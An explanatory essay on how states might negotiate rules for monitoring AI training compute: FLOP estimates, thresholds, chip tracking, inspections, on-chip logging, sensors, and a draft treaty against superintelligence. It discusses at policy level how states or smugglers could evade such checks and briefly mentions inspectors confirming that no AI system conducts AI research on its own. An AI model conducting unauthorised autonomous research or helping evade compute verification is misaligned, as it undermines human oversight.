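# Bargaining over the rules of international AI compute monitoring

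## What is compute monitoring, and what is there to bargain over?

Compute monitoring is the collection of information about the AI chips, data centres and training runs behind advanced AI models. An AI chip is a specialised processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use in large numbers to train and run models. If states could keep track of one another's chips, they could agree to limit frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and check whether others were complying. Most of the detailed proposals for such limits depend on tracking chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals, and the measures that recur include chip registries, inspections of data centres and reports on how developers use their computing power. The burdens and benefits of these measures would fall unevenly on states and companies, which gives them reason to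 bargain over what the rules should be as well as whether to have any.

### Training compute and the chips behind it

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, for instance one multiplication or one addition). Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it by multiplying four quantities:

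training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. The guide works through the case of an OpenAI image model from 2020. Training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, an older chip with a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation:

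2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, likely took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That is roughly 2,500 times as much. At the same utilisation, training it on V100s would have taken about 62,000 chips running for 100 days. Newer chips are much faster, but training runs have grown too. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP.

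Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are much harder to monitor because people can copy them and send them across a border in seconds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is unusually easy to govern because chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. An inspector can count chips and work out what they can do, and a supplier can refuse to deliver them. Very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

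None of this means that anyone has a full picture today. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Koopmanschap and Barten report, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it has identified the actual buildings for only 15% of the total. (It was looking only for large sites, so a determined effort would find more.)

Compute is also only a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the example of Tülu 405B, an open model whose makers applied a late training step to bring its answers closer to human preferences. The step took roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. Steps this small can still considerably strengthen particular abilities, including some that regulators may care about. Developers also keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute. Partly for such reasons,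 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different common measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that it covers only the first stage of training and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. A practical advantage of FLOP is that an outsider can estimate them from hardware without seeing the model.

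### Regimes, thresholds and verification

In political science, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states accept in one area of their relations. In a regime for compute monitoring, the principle might be that very large training runs concern every state, and the norm might be that states disclose them. The rules would specify what states must disclose and when, and the decision procedures would determine who judges a suspicious report.

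Much of the detail would depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or number of chips above which a rule applies. European Union law already contains two. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is a general-purpose model and that one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. A developer that crosses the higher threshold has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office.

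Proposals for international agreements differ far more. Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4's training compute was twenty times the lowest threshold, and a model could use almost fifty times as much compute as GPT-4 and stay under the highest. A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

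The choice of what compute to count could matter more than measurement error. The Joint Research Centre found that estimates from hardware and from the model's design differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The usual count, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, covers only the final version of a system. Developers also run many experiments that they later discard. The Joint Research Centre recommends excluding these, although it acknowledges that they use significant compute. A state that wanted to slow a rival's research would want to count them.

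Monitoring is collecting information about chips, data centres and training runs, while verification is judging from this and other evidence whether a party keeps its commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, and concentrates on uses of thousands of chips over several months. The methods it discusses range from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. An electricity meter at a data centre is a form of monitoring, but two states can read the same meter and disagree about whether it shows a violation, so a regime has to specify who decides.

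No international agreement to monitor training compute exists as of late 2026. In November, Canada, France and several other governments endorsed a declaration on AI safety together with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Global News describes the declaration as non-binding (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*), and BetaKit reports that the United States and Chinese governments have not signed it (*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The Straits Times reports that those two governments have agreed to communicate better about AI risks (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the US Treasury Secretary says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent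 says*, 2026). Neither agreement, as reported, lets one country see what happens in the other's data centres. On the technical side, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research and testing.

### Cheating on a deal and choosing a deal

Even when two states want an agreement, one of them may cheat. Political scientists call this an enforcement problem, and most of the technical literature addresses it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models it for a pause between two AI powers. Both gain if both pause, because the risk of catastrophe and the costs of development fall, but each is tempted to advance in secret while the other waits. Monitoring can remove the temptation if it exposes a secret advance early enough for the other side to respond. But monitoring costs money and nobody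 has to join, so in Gan's model a pause can hold only when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then the two may race, because it makes sense for each to race if it expects the other to.

States would still have something to disagree over if nobody ever cheated. Several agreements may each be better for everyone than no agreement, but each will divide the gains differently. Disagreement over which one to choose is called distributional conflict. Gan sets this aside by assuming that a pause preserves each country's share of strategic control. That is a reasonable simplification for studying whether a pause can last, but it leaves open how the two countries would settle on terms.

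In a hypothetical example, two states, a leader in frontier AI and a follower behind it, both want assurance that neither conducts a training run above some threshold. Every AI chip could keep a log of its work for a joint office to check. If the leader's firms design most of the chips, the leader gives up little, but the follower has to trust hardware that its rival made. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. Alternatively, joint teams of inspectors could visit data centres. The follower would then no longer depend on the rival's hardware, but the leader has more data centres to open to foreign inspectors, and more secrets inside them. Both states would accept either arrangement over no agreement, but the leader prefers the logs and the follower prefers the inspectors.

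Every agreement the two states could sign can be plotted on a chart, with the leader's benefit increasing to the right and the follower's increasing upwards. Having no agreement is a point near the bottom left. Some agreements are wasteful. One might require every data centre to file the same declaration with two offices, for example, and dropping one office would save both states money, moving the agreement up and to the right. The agreements that can't be improved for one state without making the other worse off form the outer edge, called the Pareto frontier. If the chip logs and the inspectors both lie on the frontier, moving from either one to the other must make one of the states worse off.

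Research that produced better sensors or more secure chips would make cheating harder, and it could push the whole frontier outwards by making monitoring cheaper or less intrusive. The two states would still have to agree on a point on that frontier, and a shared fear would not settle that choice either. Baker and colleagues cite the response to the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a grave enough threat can bring rivals to cooperate quickly. A similar shock in AI might well make almost any agreement look better than none, but the leader would still prefer the logs.

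In real negotiations the two problems are hard to separate. Inspections deter cheating, but they also expose more of one side's secrets than the other's. A government that dislikes the terms can say it doubts the verification, and outsiders may struggle to tell which objection is real.

### What each side gets without a deal

How far a party can push for its preferred terms depends partly on its outside option, which is what it gets if it stays out of an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is worth 10 points in total to the leader and the follower, and that its terms decide how they divide the points. If the talks fail, the leader gets 4 points and the follower gets 1. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less than that, which leaves 5 points to bargain over. If they split those 5 evenly, the leader ends up with 6.5 and the follower with 3.5. The leader gets nearly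 twice as much, even though both negotiate equally hard, because its outside option is better.

Suppose next that the follower builds its own chip industry and could get 3 points without a deal. Only 3 points remain to bargain over, and an even split gives the leader 5.5 and the follower 4.5. The even split is an assumption, but any fixed split that gives both sides part of what remains would also shift the terms toward the follower. So before talks begin, a state has reason to improve its own outside option by building chips, or to weaken the other side's by cutting off its access to them.

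Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The two governments' public positions fit what these shares would suggest. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, President Trump said "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), while President Xi has been calling for international cooperation on AI. This is weak evidence, since a speech can be a bargaining move and both leaders have other reasons for what they say. A country's chip count is also an imperfect measure of its outside option, meaning how well it would do without a deal. If an unrestrained race carries a serious chance of disaster for everyone, the leader's prospects without a deal are worse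 than its share of chips implies, and it should be willing to concede more.

The follower in the example signs for 3.5 points because it would get only 1 on its own. Once it can get 4 on its own, it may ask for new terms or leave. Getting favourable rules written therefore doesn't guarantee that they stay in force, so there are two questions to ask about any regime for monitoring compute: who gets the terms they want, and do the others later accept them?

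## How could training compute be checked, and what does each check reveal?

The chip logs and visiting inspectors in the example above are two of many options. Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Some methods track new chips so that none go missing on the way to a data centre. Others check what the chips in known data centres compute, or search for undeclared chips. A regime needs all of these, because a perfect record of one data centre is of little use if its owner has another that inspectors don't know about.

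### Following chips from the factory

Each new AI chip would get an identifier at the factory, and a registry would record its owner and location through packaging, sale, installation and destruction. Inspectors would check a random sample of entries. If those entries are accurate, they support the claim that no large number of chips has gone to an undeclared site. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten point to the three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), so there are few places to watch. Chips already in use are harder to register because nobody tracked them from the factory. Any government with access to a complete registry could also see how much computing power its rivals have.

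Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods the United States could set up in about a year to track the chips it exports. In the cheapest, an auditor picks chips at random and follows their paper trail from manufacturer to final facility, comparing licences, invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. This exposes little beyond commercial records, but people can forge documents, and the trail is hard to follow once foreign resellers own the chips. A more demanding method is to pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country. Avellar and Grunewald think owners could tolerate this because data centres already replace failed chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056). An international version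 would presumably need a more neutral collection point than an American embassy.

Before an on-site inspection, the owner files a declaration with a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors visit, count the chips, compare a random sample with the list and confirm that the equipment works. They can leave cameras in tamper-evident housings to show whether anyone removes chips between visits, much as nuclear inspectors do. Where visits are too expensive, staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them over a live link. None of this takes special technology, but inspectors must be alert to deception. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that chip smugglers staged an inspection. A count shows how many chips a site holds but not what they compute. An inspection also exposes the site's layout and size, and the host has to trust the foreigners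 it lets in.

Chips could also report their locations remotely. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. Timings from several servers give overlapping circles, and the chip must be in the overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this reasoning to rule out false claims about where a chip is. The result is coarse, which limits what it reveals. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it typically narrows the location only to a country. That paper proposes a secure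 processor, the FlexHEG, that would sit beside the AI chip and could prove the chip is in a permitted area without revealing its position.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the same earlier study for a total below $1 million over several years. Both estimates are tiny compared with the price of the chips. Engineers have built a rough prototype on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which uses servers Nvidia runs. The method works only if the chip is installed and online and its key stays secret. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on a rival location system, Nvidia's opt-in service reports only whether a chip is inside the permitted region and leaves any response to others.

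### Checking what the chips compute

Knowing where a chip is does not show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The most direct way to find out is to have the chip keep a record. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, a security feature called secure boot lets the chip run only approved system software. That software logs the model, code and data the chip works on and signs the log with a key the owner cannot read. An inspector checks the signature and compares the log with the owner's declaration. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets both sides encrypt their data so that only one agreed program can read it, and that program can release just a "pass" or "fail" result. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

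Hardware could limit what a chip does as well as record it. A counter could stop the chip at a cap, or the chip could need a new digital licence periodically and lose most of its speed without one. Such features could take up little of the chip. One design that Ansari reviews has 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, or up to 400 million in all, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. It is harder to stop an owner who has the chip from tampering with them. H100s already count their operations, but engineers built those counters for debugging. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security features from Intel and AMD, and that manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

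If such hardware worked, it would support more precise claims than any other technical method and could reveal very little other information. But everyone would have to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever issues the licences.

Separate devices avoid some of that dependence. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and a trusted computer compares it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for a data centre's link to the outside, where there is less traffic to capture. Capturing everything that passes between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware around those chips. A tap could also be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, oversee its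 manufacture and take apart randomly chosen devices.

Sensors are simpler and reveal less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, answering queries and training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is impressive for a method that needs no access to code. However, the test involved one chip and a small model, and the method depends on a reliable recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the owner's hardware. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than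 1,000 an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals.

Inspectors can rerun part of the training to check that a declared model came from the declared code and data, which a sensor can't show. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's internal numbers and records the data used between saves. It also gives the inspectors a hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record later. The inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results with the saved numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which develops a scheme of this kind for customers of AI companies, allows a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

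Inspectors need to rerun only a fairly small sample of the recorded stretches of training. If 1% of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In practice, a rerun may miss some false records, and Baker and colleagues call for further tests as well.

Reruns also feed into what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that verified work explains and ask whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can explain all but 200,000. An H100 has a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the remainder allows

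200,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The unexplained compute from one month is less than a third of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest cap on total training compute in the proposals. After four such months, the total would exceed that cap, even though the inspectors had accounted for 97% of the chip-hours. Small errors matter much less if the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP.

Reruns require a developer to hand over its code, data and model, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns in a shared cluster. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, and the developer's side would control everything that left the building. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

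### Inspectors, staff and satellites

Human inspectors can check rules that are hard to express in FLOP. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China station inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and records of compute use. They could also walk through the data centres, question employees and use AI systems to search the files. Their findings could support claims such as "no AI system here is doing AI research on its own", or that late training improves only permitted skills. Companies already keep most of the logs for their own purposes. The drawbacks are that inspectors would see nearly everything and would rely partly on the company's own records.

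Employees may know about violations that inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential reporting channels, rewards for whistleblowers and regular interviews limited to agreed questions. Hundreds of people work on a typical frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet is hard, but the number could fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

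Satellites and intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission. Analysts look in satellite images for the cooling equipment of a large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this reliable for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match the site's total performance). They base this figure on a single study, in which software identified every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months, and one with 1,000 could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Satellites are therefore of some use for enforcing a high compute threshold, but can't support a low one by themselves.

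Intelligence agencies can add evidence from informants and intercepted messages, but they may be unwilling to show it to other countries. States with weak agencies would have to rely on the stronger agencies of other states.

### How six layers cover one another's gaps

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six layers. They want inspectors to be able to establish four things:

- declared models and outputs came from the declared code and data;
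- those models have the properties that the rules require;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, establish all four without the other layers. The six layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors combined with reruns, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

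Each kind of check makes up for weaknesses in others. Features inside chips could give the most exact record. Taps and sensors can be added to chips already in use, but they work from outside the chip and leave a margin of error. Tampering with either kind of equipment takes skilled people, any of whom might talk, so the checks that rely on people also protect the technical ones.

If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but some would probably fail together. Taps and sensors may both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, and a government that tightly controls its staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

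### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Avellar and Grunewald rate a different set by maturity and by effectiveness in policing exports.

| Method | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Established; high effectiveness |
| Trade data or export documents | Deployable now | Relatively established; low |
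| Live video inspection | Not rated | Relatively established; medium |
| Random return of chips | Not rated | Novel; high |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Not rated separately |
| Location reports from signal delay | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Novel; high |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection | Not rated |
| Operation counters on chips | Needs research | Not rated |
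| Cryptographic proof of training, including reruns | Needs research | Not rated |
| Remote off-switches | Needs research | Not rated |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | Not rated |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He estimates that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. They say that the vast majority of the methods in their survey need years of research, but that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin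 with little preparation.

The ratings differ partly because they assume different opponents. A location check that hinders smugglers is useful for export controls even if a determined government could defeat it. For a treaty between major powers, such a government is the main concern. Ansari's standard for this case is that tampering should leave traces, since no hardware is likely to withstand a state completely.

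Some of the missing technology is now in testing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware company Amodo, reports that Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the checks and publishes what it finds. This account comes from a company building the technology, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

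### Inspectors now or hardware first?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make this possible. Whether an agreement has to wait for these tools is disputed. If governments insist on such a scheme, an agreement may be years away.

Choussat and Khoja think the wait is unnecessary because their inspectors need no new inventions. They also argue that opening the labs would do less harm than people assume because the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign agencies can recruit insiders or break into networks. This argument seems hasty. Spies get fragments, often late and at some risk, and a company can respond by improving its security. An inspector with continuous access to the code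 would learn far more, and the company would have agreed not to shut the inspector out.

Whole-lab inspection also covers only the labs that inspectors know about. To find the rest, Choussat and Khoja would rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search, so inspectors would still need good chip tracking outside the labs.

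The surveys still largely support Choussat and Khoja on the central point. Scher and Thiergart also hold that more physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is an extreme version of this approach. It requires continuous on-site checks, and chips must be powered down when the checks can't give enough assurance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much secrecy governments would give up to have an agreement several years sooner. Governments could also start with inspectors and bring in less intrusive methods as these become reliable, which is roughly what Choussat and Khoja have in mind.

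### Who bears the cost of each check

The leader in the earlier example disliked inspections because it had more secrets to expose, and inspecting a whole lab would expose far more than visiting a data centre. The follower may also want to hide things, such as military projects or a shortage of working chips that would weaken its position in later talks. But where the most valuable secrets are about how to build better models, the leader has more to lose from intrusive inspection.

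When the two states had 10 points to divide, the leader got 6.5 and would have refused anything below 4. Suppose inspections leak know-how worth 3 points from the leader to the follower. The leader is left with 3.5 and rejects the agreement, although it is still worth 10 points in total and nobody has cheated. The follower could save the deal by conceding half a point elsewhere. Technology that cut the leak to 2.5 points or less would also save it, so whether the states reach a deal can depend on better privacy protection.

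If the leader's firms design the chips, chip-based checks put the burden on the follower, which might even need the leader's permission to keep its data centres running. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote off-switches and location locks, because these would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States. One suggestion is to require a majority of a group of governments to approve any licence, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. If the follower made its own chips, the leader would have the same reason to distrust them.

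Jointly built taps and sensors come closest to equal treatment of the two sides, because the same open design would go into both countries' data centres. However, they might require one device per chip, in which case the side with more chips would have to install more devices.

Some checks may be in place before any negotiation begins. Avellar and Grunewald designed their proposals for US export rules, which foreign buyers must accept to get American chips, and they suggest that the same methods could later be used to monitor international agreements. In that case, many of the world's chips would already be subject to the leader's preferred checks when talks began, and the follower would have to argue for replacing them or adding others.

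## Which terms of an agreement decide who gains and who pays?

Besides checks, the parties have to settle how high the threshold is, which chips and sites it covers, who makes decisions, who pays, who shares in the benefits, what follows a violation, and when the rules change or end. On each point, wording that suits one kind of state or company puts another at a disadvantage.

### The threshold and existing models

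A limit on training compute restrains only developers that would otherwise exceed it. If the limit is above the follower's largest training run but below the leader's, it restrains only the leader, and the follower can keep increasing the size of its runs until it reaches the limit. A much lower limit stops both and also affects universities and countries with few chips. Chip sellers would lose orders under a low limit, so they have reason to ask for a high one.

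An agreement can also require countries to disclose training runs above a threshold instead of banning them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a US–Chinese agreement under which either country could exceed the threshold if it declared the run in advance and let the other monitor it. Each would get warning of the other's progress, which suits two countries that expect any lead to be brief. If a large lead could become permanent, the follower would still welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to join.

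Exempting models that developers finished before the agreement favours the countries and companies that own the best ones, because nobody may train a rival above the limit. Customers who depend on those models gain too. Countries and companies that are behind might prefer them withdrawn, but that is impractical for open models, since anyone could have a copy.

### Which chips and sites count

A rule that covers only sites above a certain size spares small owners, so countries with a few university clusters will want a high limit. The states most worried about cheating will want a low one, because a state can escape monitoring by spreading its chips over many sites just below the limit.

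Rules can apply to chips based on where they are or who owns them. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that US rules at the time required American companies to report large computing jobs they ran for foreign customers. An international rule based on ownership would give the United States authority over data centres in many other countries. The host countries would do better under a rule based on location.

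Military sites are a harder case. A government with large military AI programmes gains from exempting them, and it could also move civilian work onto a base to avoid monitoring. States without such programmes gain nothing from the exemption and lose some assurance that others are complying. Negotiators have excluded the activity that most needed inspection before. War on the Rocks recounts that in 1963 the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed later that year excluded underground tests, the ones that required inspectors. A compute agreement that excluded military data centres might be easier to sign for the same reason, but those centres would be an obvious place for a secret training run.

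### Who decides

The two strongest states would gain most from a small council in which each has a veto. States with few chips would gain from majority voting, because there are many of them. An independent technical agency would favor neither group as strongly, although states with many AI experts would probably supply much of its staff.

Who gains from a veto also depends on what it covers. A veto over changes to the rules protects whoever prefers the original ones, while a veto over individual training runs lets its holder block other countries' projects, even those well within the limits.

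### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose monitoring costs $1 billion a year. If every state paid in proportion to its AI compute, the United States would pay about $720 million and China about $100 million, based on the shares that Bogaart and colleagues report. If the United States and China split the bill equally instead, each would pay $500 million, about five times China's proportional share. Other states would then pay nothing, but they would have less say over the budget.

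Paying for inspections is probably a smaller loss than the profits and military advantages that a ban on larger models takes away. Most of the loss from the ban falls on the leader and its companies, but the follower also loses whatever it could have gained by catching up.

Benefit sharing can make up for some of these losses. States without their own AI industry gain if membership brings chips, access to models or a share of the profits. The companies that own the models would rather sell access than share it, and the leading state may not want to strengthen a rival. Even so, sharing may be the cheapest way to bring in states that have little to fear from an AI race they aren't part of.

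### What follows a violation

If a council rules on each suspected violation, members with a veto can protect themselves and their allies. Automatic penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries, are better for weak states, which couldn't punish a great power on their own. Penalties that rely on sanctions or force favour the states with the largest economies and armed forces.

The American defence-policy think tank NIPP (2026) expects AI regulation with China to put the United States at a disadvantage. It argues that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing them, whereas treaties are legally enforced in its partners' markets. This is a reason for the United States to reject any agreement that leaves enforcement to each country's own authorities. The argument has less force against an agreement that puts American inspectors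 in Chinese data centres, since they could see violations themselves. However, their access wouldn't by itself allow the United States to punish violations, and NIPP's complaint is mostly about punishment.

### Revision and expiry

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned earlier. At that rate, after three years a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a level of ability that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Developers gain if lowering the threshold requires everyone's consent, while states that fear the technology gain if a technical agency can lower it quickly.

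The end date matters most to states whose position is changing. A state that is behind but building its own chip industry will want a short agreement, because it can bargain for better terms next time. A leading state that expects to lose its lead should want a long one. If the agreement lapses without a replacement, the states with the most working chips will have an advantage when competition resumes.

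### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published the draft treaty in November 2025. It is intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until doing so is safe, which the researchers think could take decades.

The draft divides training runs into three bands:

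- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, no approval is necessary.

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. These models can stay in use, but any further training on them counts as post-training and must stay below 10²³ FLOP. The researchers argue that governments can still prevent large modifications, even to open models.

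The limit on post-training still leaves owners a lot of room. The late training step of Tülu 405B, described earlier, used only a twentieth of the compute that requires approval. The owner of a strong model could keep making changes of that size without approval, while a competitor couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Separate limits on AI research would prevent some of these improvements, depending on how strictly inspectors enforced those limits.

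The draft treaty also covers chips that nobody is using for training. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. The rule applies to all clusters within a party's jurisdiction, with no exception for military ones. Parties get 120 days to find their chips and bring them into these facilities. After that, they must update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners keep their property and may use it remotely.

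The figure of 16 comes from how long a small cluster would need to break the rules. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and would need five years to reach 10²⁴:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

The Executive Council starts with the United States and China as its only members. It appoints the director of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day, and each member can veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the director can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other states may join the council later or take part in its debates by invitation. Council members pay the regular budget.

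The United States and China can each refuse any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, anywhere in the world. An American or Chinese inspector could therefore stop a French run, but France has no equivalent power over American runs. In return, France pays nothing towards the regular budget and gets assurance that neither superpower is building superintelligence.

The draft would put countries that stay out at a serious disadvantage. Only parties may own or operate AI infrastructure that needs supervision, and the coalition would keep chips and chip-making machines from everyone else. The draft offers security and access to permitted AI as inducements, with economic sanctions where these are not enough. Under its definitions, any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove intent. If diplomacy and sanctions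 fail, the coalition could disrupt the project by other means.

The researchers acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. They estimate that lead at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. "Cedes" seems too strong, at least at the start, because the exemption lets American companies keep their best models and the training ban stops Chinese companies from building better ones. But the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and would share control of the rules equally with a country that has far less computing power.

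### Chips in return for regulation

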